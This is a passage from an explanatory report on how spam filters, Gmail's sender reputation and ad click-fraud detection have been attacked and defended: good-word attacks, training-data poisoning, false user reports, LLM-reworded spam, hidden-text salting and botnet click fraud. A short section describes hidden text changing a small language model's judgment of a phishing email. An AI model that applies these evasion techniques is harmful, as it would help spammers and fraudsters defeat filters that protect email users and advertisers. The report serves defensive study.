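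Before retraining, adding the first good words found cut the amount of spam that naive Bayes blocked by 63%, and adding the strongest ones cut it by 87%. For maximum entropy, both reductions were above 99%. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much disguised spam as they had blocked before the attacks, with differences of less than 1.5%. A company could therefore keep maximum entropy, the more accurate filter, as long as it retrained often.

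The test favoured the filters, however, because the disguises in both halves used the same 1,000 words, and Lowd and Meek chose the amount of extra weight by what worked best on test data. They also wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that companies can retrain faster than spammers can find new words, but the experiment did not test this. It showed that a filter recovers once it has labelled examples of an attack. Like DC-1, though, a filter gets those examples only after people report them, and by then a spammer may have another list of words.

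According to *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), filters for spam text messages are still commonly retrained at intervals to keep up with drift, and deliberate attacks remain a serious problem for them. Researchers often try to make filters more resistant by adding disguised spam to the training data, much as Lowd and Meek did, but a filter trained on one kind of disguise may still fail against another.

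### Did added words work in practice?

Spammers added words to their messages, but people in the industry disagreed about whether this helped. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noted that opinions seemed to depend on which kind of filter a person or company made. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold filters that did not use Bayesian methods, claimed that added words could defeat Bayesian filters. Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, claimed that such tricks had little or no effect. Paul Graham, whose filter was Bayesian, was on the same side. So was Graham-Cumming, to some extent, since he worked on the Bayesian filter POPFile.

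Graham argued that the most innocent words, such as friends' names and terms used at work, differ from person to person, so a spammer can't know them. Graham-Cumming's tests supported this. When he added random words to a spam message, only 0.04% of the altered messages got past POPFile. He eventually found a small set of words that worked, but only after sending 10,000 messages to a single user and using hidden images to detect which ones had arrived. An email program that blocks remote images would have stopped him.

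Wittel and Wu reported in 2004 that adding 50 common English words to a spam message was enough to get it past the filter SpamBayes, but that the same trick failed against another filter, CRM-114. Critics replied that the test messages had very little header information. Headers are the technical lines that record a message's sender and route, and Bayesian filters use them heavily.

Graham-Cumming also tried flooding a filter's training data with 341,700 messages, each containing one meaningless word, to dilute the evidence against ordinary spam words. This got 101 extra spam messages through. He concluded that these kinds of attacks were "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

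That conclusion is fair for a filter trained on one person's mail, but less convincing for a company like Hotmail. A shared filter can't rely on the names of your friends, and it is harder to keep spammers from getting feedback when any of them can open an account. Graham's disagreement with Lowd and Meek probably comes mostly from this difference. None of these tests measured how much real spam reached people because of added words, so the attack's cost to email providers remains unknown.

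### Stopping good words from cancelling bad ones

Good word attacks work because the filter adds up the scores of all the words in an email, so enough innocent words can outweigh the suspicious ones. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge tried to prevent this in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (2008) by splitting each email into parts and blocking the whole email if any part looked like spam.

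They tried several ways of splitting a message. The simplest was to cut it in half, on the theory that spammers usually put the extra words at the beginning or the end. The most successful method sorted the words into three groups by whether they were typical of spam, typical of legitimate mail or neutral. Added good words then ended up in a different group from the sales pitch and could no longer offset it.

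Jorgensen and colleagues took 36,674 messages from a 2006 public collection, ordered them by date, and trained filters on each batch and tested them on the next. They added up to 500 good words to half the spam in each test batch. They set each filter's threshold so that 90% of the messages it flagged were spam.

| Filter | Spam caught with no added words | Spam caught with 500 words added to half of it |
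| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Message cut in half | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Words sorted into three groups | 96.3% | 92.7% |

Only half of the spam contained added words, so naive Bayes's detection rate of 50% suggests that it missed nearly all of those messages. Sorting the words into groups lowered the detection rate by about two percentage points on ordinary spam but raised it by more than 40 under attack, without retraining on disguised messages. Jorgensen and colleagues considered this a major advantage over retraining, which works only if the next attack uses the same good words as the last.

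A simpler defense is to ignore good words altogether. In tests, this made the filter immune to added words, but the filter never caught more than about 76% of the spam, because good words also help identify legitimate mail.

Spammers could still respond by scattering the good words throughout the message instead of putting them at the end. This cut the share of spam caught by the halving method from 67.3% to 50.6%. When Jorgensen and colleagues added every good word that a filter used to every spam message, even the best version caught only 74%, with many more false positives. They considered all the filters defeated then, though no real spammer would know so much. They also left out misspelled words, which would presumably be a bigger threat to this defence because it depends on recognising the suspicious words that remain.

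### Spam reworded by language models

Lowd and Meek suggested that a language model could turn good words into sentences. Such models were far cruder then, and today a spammer can have one reword the whole message. Rewording removes suspicious words as well as adding innocent ones. It resembles the synonym version of Dalvi and colleagues' game, except that the spammer isn't limited to replacing one word at a time.

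Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, ran an early test with GPT-3.5 Turbo and SpamAssassin, a popular open-source filter. They had the model reword spam that SpamAssassin had caught so that it sounded less like spam, at a cost of about 0.17 cents per message. The filter let through 9.4% of the reworded messages when they kept their original headers and 73.7% when most of the headers were removed. A simpler program that replaced suspicious words with milder ones got at most 0.4% of messages through.

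The 9.4% figure is a better guide than the 73.7% to what a spammer might have gained. The 73.7% comes from only 137 messages, because SpamAssassin depended so heavily on the headers that, without them, it missed 91% of the spam before any rewording. The spam was also nearly 20 years old. The 9.4% suggests that rewording helps, but that a filter with other evidence still catches most of the spam. Critics had raised the same issue about Wittel and Wu's test 20 years earlier.

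Researchers have seen similar effects on phishing, in which a fraudulent email tries to get the reader to reveal a password or open a harmful file. *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) tested Gmail's filter, SpamAssassin and the commercial filter Proofpoint on phishing emails before and after a language model reworded them. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) describes the result as a substantial drop in detection. One likely reason is that phishing emails written by language models are closer in wording to legitimate email than older phishing emails were, as *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) found for the emails generated in its study.

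All of these researchers produced the reworded emails themselves. The best evidence about what spammers actually send comes from Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), who studied mail from Barracuda, an email security company, in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*. Their main difficulty was that nobody knows for certain who or what wrote a spam message, so they tested their detection methods on emails from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which people had almost certainly written, and measured how often the methods wrongly identified them as written by a model. They estimated that by April 2025 language models were writing about 51% of the spam in the data, but only 14% of the business email compromise, a targeted fraud that typically asks a senior employee for a wire transfer.

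Some of the spam messages appeared to be reworded versions of each other. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) suggests that spammers were testing which wordings got past defences and attracted more clicks. If so, they were running something like Lowd and Meek's active attack, but with entire messages instead of single words. The spammers' tactics had changed little in other ways. The model-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical mistakes, but they were about as urgent as those written by people.

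Wei Hao, the lead author, told Columbia Engineering that better writing makes spam harder to detect, but Asaf Cidon, another member of the team, thought there was no need to worry as long as the spam was only text, according to Shein (2025), in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*. Their data can't show who is right because they include only emails that Barracuda detected, so any spam that escaped detection because of rewording would be missing.

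A company cannot assume that a filter that handles one language model's writing will handle another's. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested five phishing detectors from universities and five from industry on text that language models had produced in different ways. They concluded that defenders need to test against a range of models and methods. Retraining a filter on a single word list had a narrower version of the same problem.

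### Hidden text in current spam

Spammers also still use a version of the original good word attack. They add irrelevant text to an email and use its formatting to make that text invisible, so the recipient sees only the scam, while a filter that reads the underlying code processes both. The security group Cisco Talos calls this hidden text salting and reported an increase in January 2025.

Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*, based on monitoring from March 2024 to July 2025, describes several emails that contained hidden text. One impersonated PayPal and included a hidden sentence with good news about an order. Another posed as a message from a health insurer and included a hidden line about soup recipes. In another, hidden French words led Microsoft's software to misidentify the language of an English email, which could help the email avoid filters designed for English.

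Filters that use a language model instead of word weights can have the same weakness. Cisco Talos gave the full code of a phishing email to GPT-4o mini, a small model, and asked about the email's intent. A little hidden text changed the answer from "neutral" to "positive". The demonstration used a single email, so it doesn't show how often such tricks work.

Hiding the text gives the company a new clue, because Cisco Talos found hidden content far more often in spam than in legitimate mail. Honest senders also hide parts of an email, for example to show different layouts on phones and computers, so hidden content isn't proof of spam. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined ten kinds of disguise in 386 real phishing emails and found a similar pattern. Emails that put their text inside images tended to get lower spam scores, while those with faulty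 formatting code tended to get higher ones, so some disguises may do the spammer more harm than good.

Cisco Talos recommends removing invisible text before filtering a message, so that the filter analyses roughly what the recipient will see. This would defeat hidden good words even if spammers kept changing them. It would not help against visible text that a language model has made to look ordinary. To catch that, a filter needs evidence from outside the text, such as the sender's past behaviour.

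## Gmail: sender reputation and reports from users

In *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (2006), Google engineer Bradley Taylor described how Gmail was already judging senders by their past behaviour. A year later, in *The War Against Spam*, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen called spam filtering a success for machine learning, on the evidence that users rarely felt the need to check their spam folders. But they published no error rates, and most of the paper is about problems Google was still struggling with.

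Gmail's filter had several overlapping layers. Engineers wrote some rules by hand, and a learning algorithm inferred others from past mail. The algorithm combined elements of decision trees and logistic regression. It ran on many machines because one machine could not hold all the training messages in memory and might not even hold the full list of features. A clustering program grouped similar items. Gmail also used sender reputation, a score for an email source based on how much spam and legitimate mail it has sent.

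### How a sender's score changes

A reputation is only useful if spammers can't easily send mail in somebody else's name. Gmail checked senders using SPF, in which the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and DomainKeys, the forerunner of today's DKIM, in which the sender's server adds a cryptographic signature. Many domains used neither, so Gmail also guessed which servers belonged to a domain. Metro (2007), in *Gmail's spam filtering*, summarised Taylor's figures, which showed that Gmail could authenticate 74% of legitimate mail, but also about 40% of spam. Authentication doesn't show whether a message is wanted, because spammers can register domains and authenticate their mail like anyone else.

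The reputation was the percentage of a sender's mail that was legitimate. Gmail based it on how its filter had classified the sender's earlier messages and on how often users had clicked "Report Spam" or "Not Spam". In simplified form:

reputation = 100 × legitimate messages / all messages

Suppose a shop has sent 1,000 messages, and the filter passed 900 and blocked 100. The shop's reputation is 90. Users then report 150 of the delivered messages as spam and mark 20 of the blocked ones as legitimate. If each click moves a message from one count to the other, the shop now has 900 − 150 + 20 = 770 legitimate messages, and its reputation falls to 77.

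Metro gave 5 and 80 as example thresholds. Gmail would treat all mail from senders below 5 as spam and all mail from senders above 80 as legitimate, and send the rest to a statistical filter. The shop would therefore lose its automatic delivery. A good word attack would not help a spammer with a score below 5, because the words would not affect the decision.

Honest companies had a lot to gain from a high reputation score. In 2007 five large American internet providers were planning to charge businesses for guaranteed delivery of their email. Gmail's creator, Buchheit (2007), replied in *Email blackmail is unnecessary* that a good reputation system could give honest senders the same guarantee for free. He quoted Taylor's example of eBay, whose score of 98.2 was enough for Gmail to let its mail through.

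Many users hardly ever open the spam folder, as Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen acknowledged. This weakens Taylor's confident claim a year earlier that the domains with scores near zero really were spammers, because users who disagreed would have rescued their mail. If a legitimate sender's score falls below the lower threshold by mistake, all its mail goes to the spam folder, where each message may count as more spam and few people will see it and object. For the same reason, users' lack of interest in their spam folders is poor evidence that the filter made few mistakes.

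### Campaigns that spread before people report them

A determined spammer, such as one phishing customers of a particular bank, could change the source and content of a campaign every hour. Google had to learn from a few examples before the next change, which left much less time than the overnight rebuilding that DC-1 offered telephone companies.

Those examples depended on users, many of whom rarely or never reported spam. Some read their Gmail in another program that had no button for reporting it. The missing reports slowed the filter down and could also mislead it, even if no attacker poisoned the data. Suppose 10,000 copies of a new phishing email get through and 5% of the recipients report it. If Google treats every delivered message without a report as legitimate when it trains the next filter, the training data will contain 500 copies labelled as spam and 9,500 labelled as legitimate.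 The filter will learn that the message is probably legitimate.

Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen avoided this problem by choosing training messages with rules of thumb, which they did not describe. They also found semi-supervised learning, or learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, very useful.

Even accurate reports could conflict. Google defined spam as anything the user didn't want, and some people want a newsletter that others report, so classifying it the same way for everyone would be wrong for some users. Google also considered filtering phishing more aggressively, because missing it could do far more harm than missing an advertisement.

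### Spammers who opened Gmail accounts

As the use of sender reputation and authentication spread, spammers began sending spam from Gmail. The messages passed every authentication check and came from a domain that other providers trusted. Google then had to filter outgoing mail, which was harder than filtering incoming mail because it often couldn't tell whether the recipient had treated a message as spam.

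Opening an account required solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Spammers opened thousands of accounts automatically and passed the puzzles to people. They paid some of these people, while others solved the puzzles to get access to another website, without knowing they were helping spammers.

In *Abuse at scale*, Google's Mike Hearn (2012) told a meeting of network operators that within months of Google opening registration in 2006, more than half of all mail leaving Gmail was spam. Teams of people had offered to solve CAPTCHAs for $1 per thousand. Google set up a separate team for the problem, used machine learning with hundreds of features to assess the risk of outgoing mail, asked suspicious account holders to verify a phone number, and took action against people who sold accounts. By 2012 a phone-verified account cost 12 to 15 cents, compared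 with a tenth of a cent for a solved CAPTCHA. Hearn said this made bulk spam from Gmail unprofitable.

Spammers turned to stealing existing accounts. From April 2010, they tried more than a million stolen passwords a day and got into more than 100,000 accounts a day. Google responded with a classifier that checked every login in under a tenth of a second. Hearn reported that within two years it had largely ended account hijacking through the web.

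The classifier had a false positive rate of only 0.1%, but it checked 60,000 to 100,000 logins per second. If that rate applied to all of them, it would have flagged 60 to 100 honest logins per second, whereas the hijackers had been getting into little more than one account per second. Google could tolerate so many false alarms because it could ask for further proof of identity instead of locking the account. But Bursztein, Lidzborski and Eranti (2016) noted in *Lessons learned while protecting Gmail* that phishers then changed their fake login pages to ask for that proof too.

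### Why Gmail kept its scores secret

Google could have got more reports of wrongly blocked mail by sorting each user's spam folder by score, which would have made mistakes easier to find. It could also have shown the scores to people who read their mail in other programs. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen rejected both ideas because spammers regularly tested whether their messages got through, and either change would have helped them.

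The spammer Lowd and Meek described learned only whether each test message arrived. With a visible score, a spammer could add a word to any message and see how much the score changed. A folder sorted by suspicion would reveal less, but a spammer could still send several versions of a message to an account and see which ranked lowest. Hiding this information made it harder for honest users to find their missing mail, and Google received fewer corrections.

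Google later began showing senders the reputation of their domains and IP addresses through its Postmaster Tools service, but this is ending. Spam Resource's *Google* (2025) reported that only a newer version of the service would be available from 30 September 2025. Google's *Learn about the deprecation of the old Postmaster Tools interface* gives no firm date, but confirms that the new version leaves out both reputation displays. Senders can still see how often users report their mail as spam.

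### Poisoning SpamBayes with a dictionary

Any filter that learns from incoming mail learns partly from mail that spammers wrote. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested how much damage such mail could do to SpamBayes, an open-source filter with over 700,000 downloads. The funders of their research centre at Berkeley included Cisco, IBM, Microsoft and Symantec, which suggests some corporate interest in the subject.

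Their attacker sent spam messages that each contained tens of thousands of everyday words, so that the retrained filter would block legitimate mail. If the filter blocked enough legitimate mail, the victim would switch it off and see all the spam.

SpamBayes starts by giving each word a score between 0 and 1:

word score = share of spam containing it / (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

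Suppose the training data consist of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the word "Thursday" appears in 10 of the spam messages and 40 of the legitimate ones. Its spam score is 0.2% / (0.2% + 0.8%) = 0.20, so it suggests legitimate mail. If an attacker adds 101 messages that contain the word and are labeled as spam, about 1% of the total, "Thursday" appears in 111 of 5,101 spam messages, or 2.2%, and its score rises to 0.73. With the same attack, the score of a very common word, found in 1,000 of the original spam messages and 2,000 of the legitimate ones, would rise only from 0.33 to 0.35. The attack mostly affects less common words, which are often the ones that help a filter most.

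SpamBayes adjusts the scores of rare words towards a default value, then combines the scores of up to 150 of the most telling words into one score for the message. It treats anything up to 0.15 as legitimate, anything above 0.9 as spam and the rest as "unsure". Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on a public collection of emails from the energy company Enron, with spam added. Attack messages containing the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail when they made up just 1% of the training messages. The Usenet words worked better than an English dictionary because they included slang and common misspellings.

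The attack was larger than the 1% figure suggests because each attack message was enormous. At 2% of the messages, the attack contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail. A company could easily notice emails of that size, although Nelson and colleagues thought attackers could adapt to checks on size.

A targeted attack needs far fewer words. For example, a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a rival's bid could send the customer spam containing the rival's name, its products and other words likely to appear in the bid. In the experiment, an attacker who sent 300 messages and guessed only 30% of the words in the target email changed that email's classification 60% of the time. The experiment used 20 target emails, so the 60% figure is approximate.

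Nelson and colleagues tried two defences. The first, Reject on Negative Impact, tested each new message before using it for training. It trained a filter on 20 other messages, with and without the new one, and compared how well the two versions classified 50 more. It repeated this five times and discarded the new message if it made the filter noticeably worse. This caught every dictionary message without rejecting any of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the targeted attack, because a message designed to block one future email doesn't noticeably change how the filter classifies the mail a company already has. It would also require a lot of computation for a service that receives millions of messages a day.

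The second defence reset the filter's thresholds after each training. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so higher thresholds might still separate the two. With this defence, the filter no longer classified any legitimate mail as spam. But even when the attack made up only 1% of the messages, the filter put almost all the spam in the "unsure" category, so users would have had to sort it themselves.

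### False reports against Gmail

Nelson and colleagues assumed that the victim would always label the attacker's messages as spam. They noted that an attacker who could get messages labelled as legitimate might do more harm. Gmail's "Not Spam" button gives spammers a way to get their messages labelled as legitimate.

Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead the filter. He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. This is good evidence that poisoning was a real problem for a company, not just an academic idea. Bursztein did not say how many reports the groups sent or whether any attempt succeeded, so we can learn little from his account about the damage.

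Under the simplified reputation formula, a spammer's domain has a reputation of 0 if Gmail has classified all 1,000 of its messages as spam. Sixty false "not spam" reports would raise it to 6, just above the lower threshold in Metro's example, and Gmail would start examining the spammer's messages instead of rejecting them all.

Bursztein recommended limiting how much any one user or IP address can contribute to the training data, for example by giving each further report from the same user less weight. The spammer would then need 60 accounts, which would have cost $7 to $9 at 2012 prices. A campaign of a million messages would need more than 50,000 accounts, costing at least $6,000, to pass the same threshold. The limit works much better against large campaigns than small ones, and it depends on keeping accounts expensive.

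He also advised comparing each retrained classifier with the previous one on the same mail, and testing it on a fixed collection of known attacks and normal messages before using it. This resembles Nelson and colleagues' first defence, but needs much less computation because it checks the whole classifier at once. It probably has the same weakness, since a fixed collection won't contain the future email that a targeted attack is meant to block.

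Attackers also falsely report a competitor's content to get it blocked. Bursztein warned companies not to let reports lead directly to penalties, and Facebook had similar trouble with users' reports. Hearn had already told network operators that individual spam reports were too unreliable to be useful except in large numbers.

### Misspelled words and look-alike letters

In 2016 most of Gmail's filtering still came from a large linear classifier, which adds up weighted features much as the filters in Lowd and Meek's experiments did. Bursztein, Lidzborski and Eranti credited it with catching 91.7% of spam. Rules added 4.7 percentage points and deep learning another 3.5, for a total of 99.9%. Deep learning's 3.5 points are its gain over the earlier layers, so they don't show how much spam it would have caught by itself.

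Spammers kept disguising words, for example by replacing letters with identical-looking ones from another alphabet. Many language models first split text into familiar fragments, and a disguised word produces different fragments, so the model may not connect it with the original. In *RETVec*, Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023) replaced this splitting with a method that encodes each character of a word as 24 binary digits, then uses a small neural network to convert the word into 256 numbers. They trained the network on pairs of versions of the same word, many with added errors, so that "viagra" and "v1agra" should get similar numbers.

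RETVec was tested on a news article classifier, using three programs that alter characters until the classifier makes a mistake. The attacks succeeded 71.3% of the time against a common fragment-based method and 44.8% against RETVec. RETVec also has no obvious defense against attackers who add correctly spelled words typical of legitimate email.

Google (2023) announced that using RETVec in Gmail had improved the spam detection rate by 38% and cut false positives by 19.4%. The 38% is relative to the spam that the old model missed: according to the RETVec paper, the new model caught 38% of it. In Google's test, at a fixed false positive rate of 0.8%, this raised the detection rate by about 0.51 percentage points, so the share of spam missed fell from roughly 1.3% to 0.8%.

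A year later, Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, reported that Google had trained a large language model on spam, phishing and malware. The model blocked 20% more spam than before and reviewed 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day. Wen did not say what the 20% was measured against, but it must also refer to a small part of all spam. The extra reviews may matter more, because they could help Google check reports before learning from them.

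### Stricter rules for senders

Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC. DMARC checks that the domain the recipient sees matches an authenticated one. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* says that Gmail has been stepping up enforcement since November 2025, including by rejecting messages that break the rules. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports Google's figure that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 65%. Valimail sells authentication services, and the figure doesn't show how much of that mail was spam.

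Large senders must also keep the share of their mail that users report as spam below 0.3%, and preferably below 0.1%. For a sender of 5,000 messages a day, 0.3% is 15 reports. A competitor with a few accounts on the mailing list could produce that many, so Google still has to judge whether reports are genuine. Marketing emails must include an easy way to unsubscribe, so that people who are tired of a newsletter can leave the list instead of reporting it.

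Google's *Email sender guidelines* warn against hiding content in a message's code, a trick that Cisco Talos found in recent spam. Bursztein described a spammer who used it against Gmail. The spammer noticed that when an email contained several copies of a certain kind of section, Gmail displayed only the last, so he filled an invisible earlier section with the names of reputable domains to make the email look safer to the filter.

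None of these rules stops scammers from using a trusted company's services. Google's *Our latest fraud and scams advisory*, from June 2026, describes fake renewal notices sent as Google Calendar invitations and phishing pages hidden in cloud documents to benefit from the host's reputation. It also reports that scammers register Google accounts in bulk with addresses that resemble those of police forces. Higher account prices may have made bulk spam unprofitable, but a scammer who expects a large payment from each victim can still afford the accounts.

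Google reported in *Our fight against fraud* (2026) that Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware and blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day. It had given the same two figures three years earlier (SiliconANGLE, 2023). If they are right, up to 15 million unwanted emails still get through each day, or about one every five or six months for each of Gmail's 2.5 billion users. Google doesn't explain how it counts the spam it misses, and it can't rely on users to report it all.

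## False clicks and harmful advertisements at Microsoft and Google

Advertising companies have even less idea than email providers of how much abuse they miss. Someone who receives a spam message that got past Gmail's filter can report it, but an advertiser who pays for a false click usually can't tell it from a click by a customer who looked and left.

In pay-per-click advertising, the advertiser pays each time somebody clicks on its ad. If the ad appears next to search results, the search company keeps the money. If it appears on another website, the owner of that site (the publisher) gets a share. *Understanding Fraudulent Activities in Online Ad Exchanges* (Stone-Gross, Stevens and colleagues, 2011) describes how publishers click on the ads on their own sites to earn more, and how advertisers click on a competitor's ads to use up its budget. If a florist pays $2 a click and has set a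 limit of $100 a day, 50 false clicks remove its ad for the rest of the day and leave the remaining customers to a rival.

### How publishers inflate their clicks

Stone-Gross and colleagues worked with an ad network, a broker between publishers and advertisers. They gained access to a server that controlled a botnet, a group of infected computers that a criminal operates remotely. A botnet's operator can create a website, sign up as a publisher and have the infected computers click on the site's ads. The false clicks are hard to detect because they come from ordinary people's computers.

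False clicks can also raise what a publisher earns from later visitors. The exchange that Stone-Gross and colleagues studied gave each space on a page to the ad with the highest expected payment, which it estimated like this:

value of 1,000 views = 1,000 × (payment per view + past click rate × payment per click + past action rate × payment per action)

An "action" is something like filling in a form on the advertiser's site. Suppose an ad pays 50 cents per click and nothing else. On a site where 0.2% of views have led to a click, 1,000 views are worth an estimated $1. If bots push the click rate to 1%, the estimate rises to $5. Ad networks look for sudden jumps like that as a warning sign, so a careful publisher would presumably raise the rate slowly.

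Some publishers instead deceived the network about their pages by filling them with invisible text containing expensive advertising keywords, so that the network's software would overvalue them. Spammers use the same trick when they hide innocent words in an email. Networks also sent programs to inspect the pages that clicks came from. Fraudsters responded by putting a unique code in the address of each page. When an inspection program later visited the address, the site detected that the code had already been used and showed a harmless version.

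### Why Google kept its definition of a false click secret

An advertising company takes a share of the money from every false click it bills for, so in the short run it profits from fraud. Whether to fight that fraud was enough of a question that a 2008 Stanford report was titled *Should ad networks bother fighting clickfraud (yes, they should.)*. Advertisers who stop trusting the clicks will bid less or leave, and they can also sue. Google agreed to pay $90 million to settle a class action in Arkansas, and the terms allowed an outside expert to examine its detection methods, according to ClickZ's *Google's Click-Fraud Efforts Deemed 'Reasonable'*.

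That expert was Alexander Tuzhilin, a professor of information systems at New York University. For *The Lane's Gifts v. Google Report*, he visited Google three times, read internal documents and interviewed staff. He concluded that Google's efforts were reasonable. But Search Engine Watch's *The Abridged Version* pointed out that he also found that Google had the problem under control only by the end of 2005, and that nobody can fully know whether some clicks are invalid. For example, a person who clicks on an ad and leaves after two seconds may be a bored customer or a competitor.

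Some clicks are easy to classify. If somebody double-clicks on an ad, Google could treat the second click as invalid. But if Google published all its definitions, cheats would design their clicks to pass as valid, and if it didn't, advertisers couldn't check what they were paying for. Tuzhilin called this the fundamental problem of pay-per-click advertising, as NYU Stern explains. Gmail faced a milder version when it decided to hide its spam scores, because its users weren't paying for each message.

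Without an agreed definition of click fraud, people couldn't agree on how much of it there was. In August of the same year, Google (2006) argued that several consultants had exaggerated the amount by counting "fictitious clicks", which Google had never recorded or charged for as clicks. For example, if a visitor reloads the advertiser's page, the consultant's software might count a second click. Google had an obvious interest in a low estimate, and consultants who sold protection against click fraud had an interest in a high one.

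### Counting clicks at Microsoft

The most detailed account from inside a company is Microsoft's *Click Fraud Detection* (Kitts, Zhang and colleagues, 2014). It describes five years of work on adCenter, then the third-largest search advertising platform in the United States, with about 10% of the traffic. The platform had to judge about 1 billion events an hour, worth $2.3 billion a year. At nearly 280,000 events a second, each worth about a fortieth of a cent on average, Microsoft could not afford to have a person review each one, or even to run much computation on it. But wrongly discarding 1% of the value would have cost $23 million a year, and wrongly billing 1% would have cost advertisers the same amount.

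The obvious defence is to limit the number of clicks accepted from one source. Botnets got round this by spreading their clicks thinly, a tactic that telephone researchers at Bell Labs had warned about. Some made fewer than 20 clicks a day from any one IP address or on any one link. Suppose a botnet has 10,000 computers that each click 15 times a day. If a click costs 50 cents, advertisers lose $75,000 a day, and a rule that blocks addresses with 20 or more clicks catches none of the bots. A limit of 10 would catch them, but would also affect offices and universities where many people share an address.

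Microsoft also had to decide what counts as one user, because no single identifier is reliable. A bot can delete its cookies, the small files by which a website recognises a browser, and look like a new visitor every time. It can also keep the cookie and change its address. Microsoft therefore used several overlapping definitions of a user. If a bot makes 200 clicks from one address and deletes its cookies after each, a count by cookie shows 200 users with one click each, but a count by address shows one user with 200 clicks. To escape notice, the bot's operator must keep every count low, which requires more computers for the same number of clicks. However, honest people are also more likely to look suspicious, since an office that shares an address may fail one count even though it passes the others.

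The company also replayed known attacks through the system to test whether it still caught them. Old attacks are worth keeping because fraudsters can return to them, as the spammer did in Dalvi and colleagues' simulated contest.

### Readable rules, and ads for bots

Microsoft chose a collection of rules that people could read over one large model trained to score every click. For example, a rule might discard further clicks after five clicks on the same ad from the same address within an hour (the numbers are invented).

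Readable rules make mistakes easier to trace. When an advertiser or publisher disputes a payment, an analyst can find the rule that discarded the clicks. If a rule starts discarding good clicks, perhaps because a mobile phone company has put thousands of customers behind one IP address, the analyst can switch off that rule alone. Retraining a large model changes many weights at once, so correcting one error can cause others, and at a billion events an hour a small error soon becomes expensive. An analyst can also write a rule for a new attack without first collecting thousands of labelled examples, which hardly exist for clicks.

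Stone-Gross and colleagues noted that fixed rules work only for known patterns, and that comparing a publisher with its own history is a better way to notice when fraudsters change tactics. DC-1 similarly compared telephone customers with their own past behavior. Rules also accumulate, as AT&T had found with its 30,000 thresholds.

When Microsoft detected a bot, it kept serving ads to it. If the ads stopped, the bot's operator could tell that the latest change hadn't worked, adjust the bot's timing, address or browser, and try again, much like the spammer in Lowd and Meek's active attack. If the ads keep coming and Microsoft doesn't bill for the clicks, the operator learns nothing from each test because the result is always the same.

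An operator who is also a publisher will eventually find out that Microsoft is rejecting clicks, because the payments will be too small. But each payment covers many clicks over a long period, so the operator can't easily tell from it which ones Microsoft rejected. An operator who only wants to drain a competitor's budget doesn't get even that information, because the competitor receives the bill.

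### Why missed click fraud is hard to measure

An advertising company can count the clicks it discards as invalid, but that count doesn't give the rate of fraud, because invalid clicks also include accidental double clicks and visits from harmless programs, such as those that index the web for search engines. The count also doesn't show how accurately the company identifies invalid clicks, because a system that discarded the same number at random would produce the same figure.

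One way to find a dishonest publisher is to look for an unusually high share of invalid clicks. Some honest publishers will have a high share too, so a company needs to investigate further before it can fairly stop paying a publisher.

The fraud this method misses is harder to measure. Suppose a company confirms $1 million of fraudulent revenue, of which the method found $600,000. That looks like 60%, but if another $1 million went unnoticed, the method found only 30% of the total. The unnoticed fraud is also likely to be the kind the method is worst at detecting, because the method relies on the company's own rules to identify invalid clicks. A publisher whose bots get past those rules has a low rate of recorded invalid clicks and so appears honest.

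Better labels would require someone outside the company to know whether some of the clicks were genuine. *Detecting Click Fraud in Online Advertising* describes a September 2012 competition for which BuzzCity, a mobile advertising business in Singapore, supplied real data. The 127 entrants had to separate fraudulent publishers from normal ones. Sharing data this way allows a fair comparison of methods, but the entrants could only be judged against fraud that somebody had already identified.

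### Advertisers who are the attackers

Google had to deal with harmful advertisements as well as false clicks. Some advertisers sold counterfeit goods, promised weight loss without diet or exercise, hid the real price, or sent people to pages that stole passwords or installed malware. *Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley, Otey and colleagues, 2011) described the system Google was using to block such advertisements.

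Such ads also hurt honest advertisers. *Exploring the Dynamics of Search Advertiser Fraud*, a study of Microsoft's Bing, points out that these advertisers face unfair competition from those who break the rules, and that users who have a bad experience may stop trusting ads altogether.

A spam filter can put a doubtful message in a folder where the user may still find it, but Google's ad system had no such folder. If it allowed a harmful ad, somebody might lose their savings, and if it blocked an honest one, a business lost customers and Google lost a paying client. Sculley and colleagues therefore refused to accept more of one error to get fewer of the other. A single classifier with one threshold can't avoid that tradeoff, so they used two thresholds. The system blocked ads that were almost certainly harmful and allowed ads that were almost certainly fine, and human experts could examine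 the rest.

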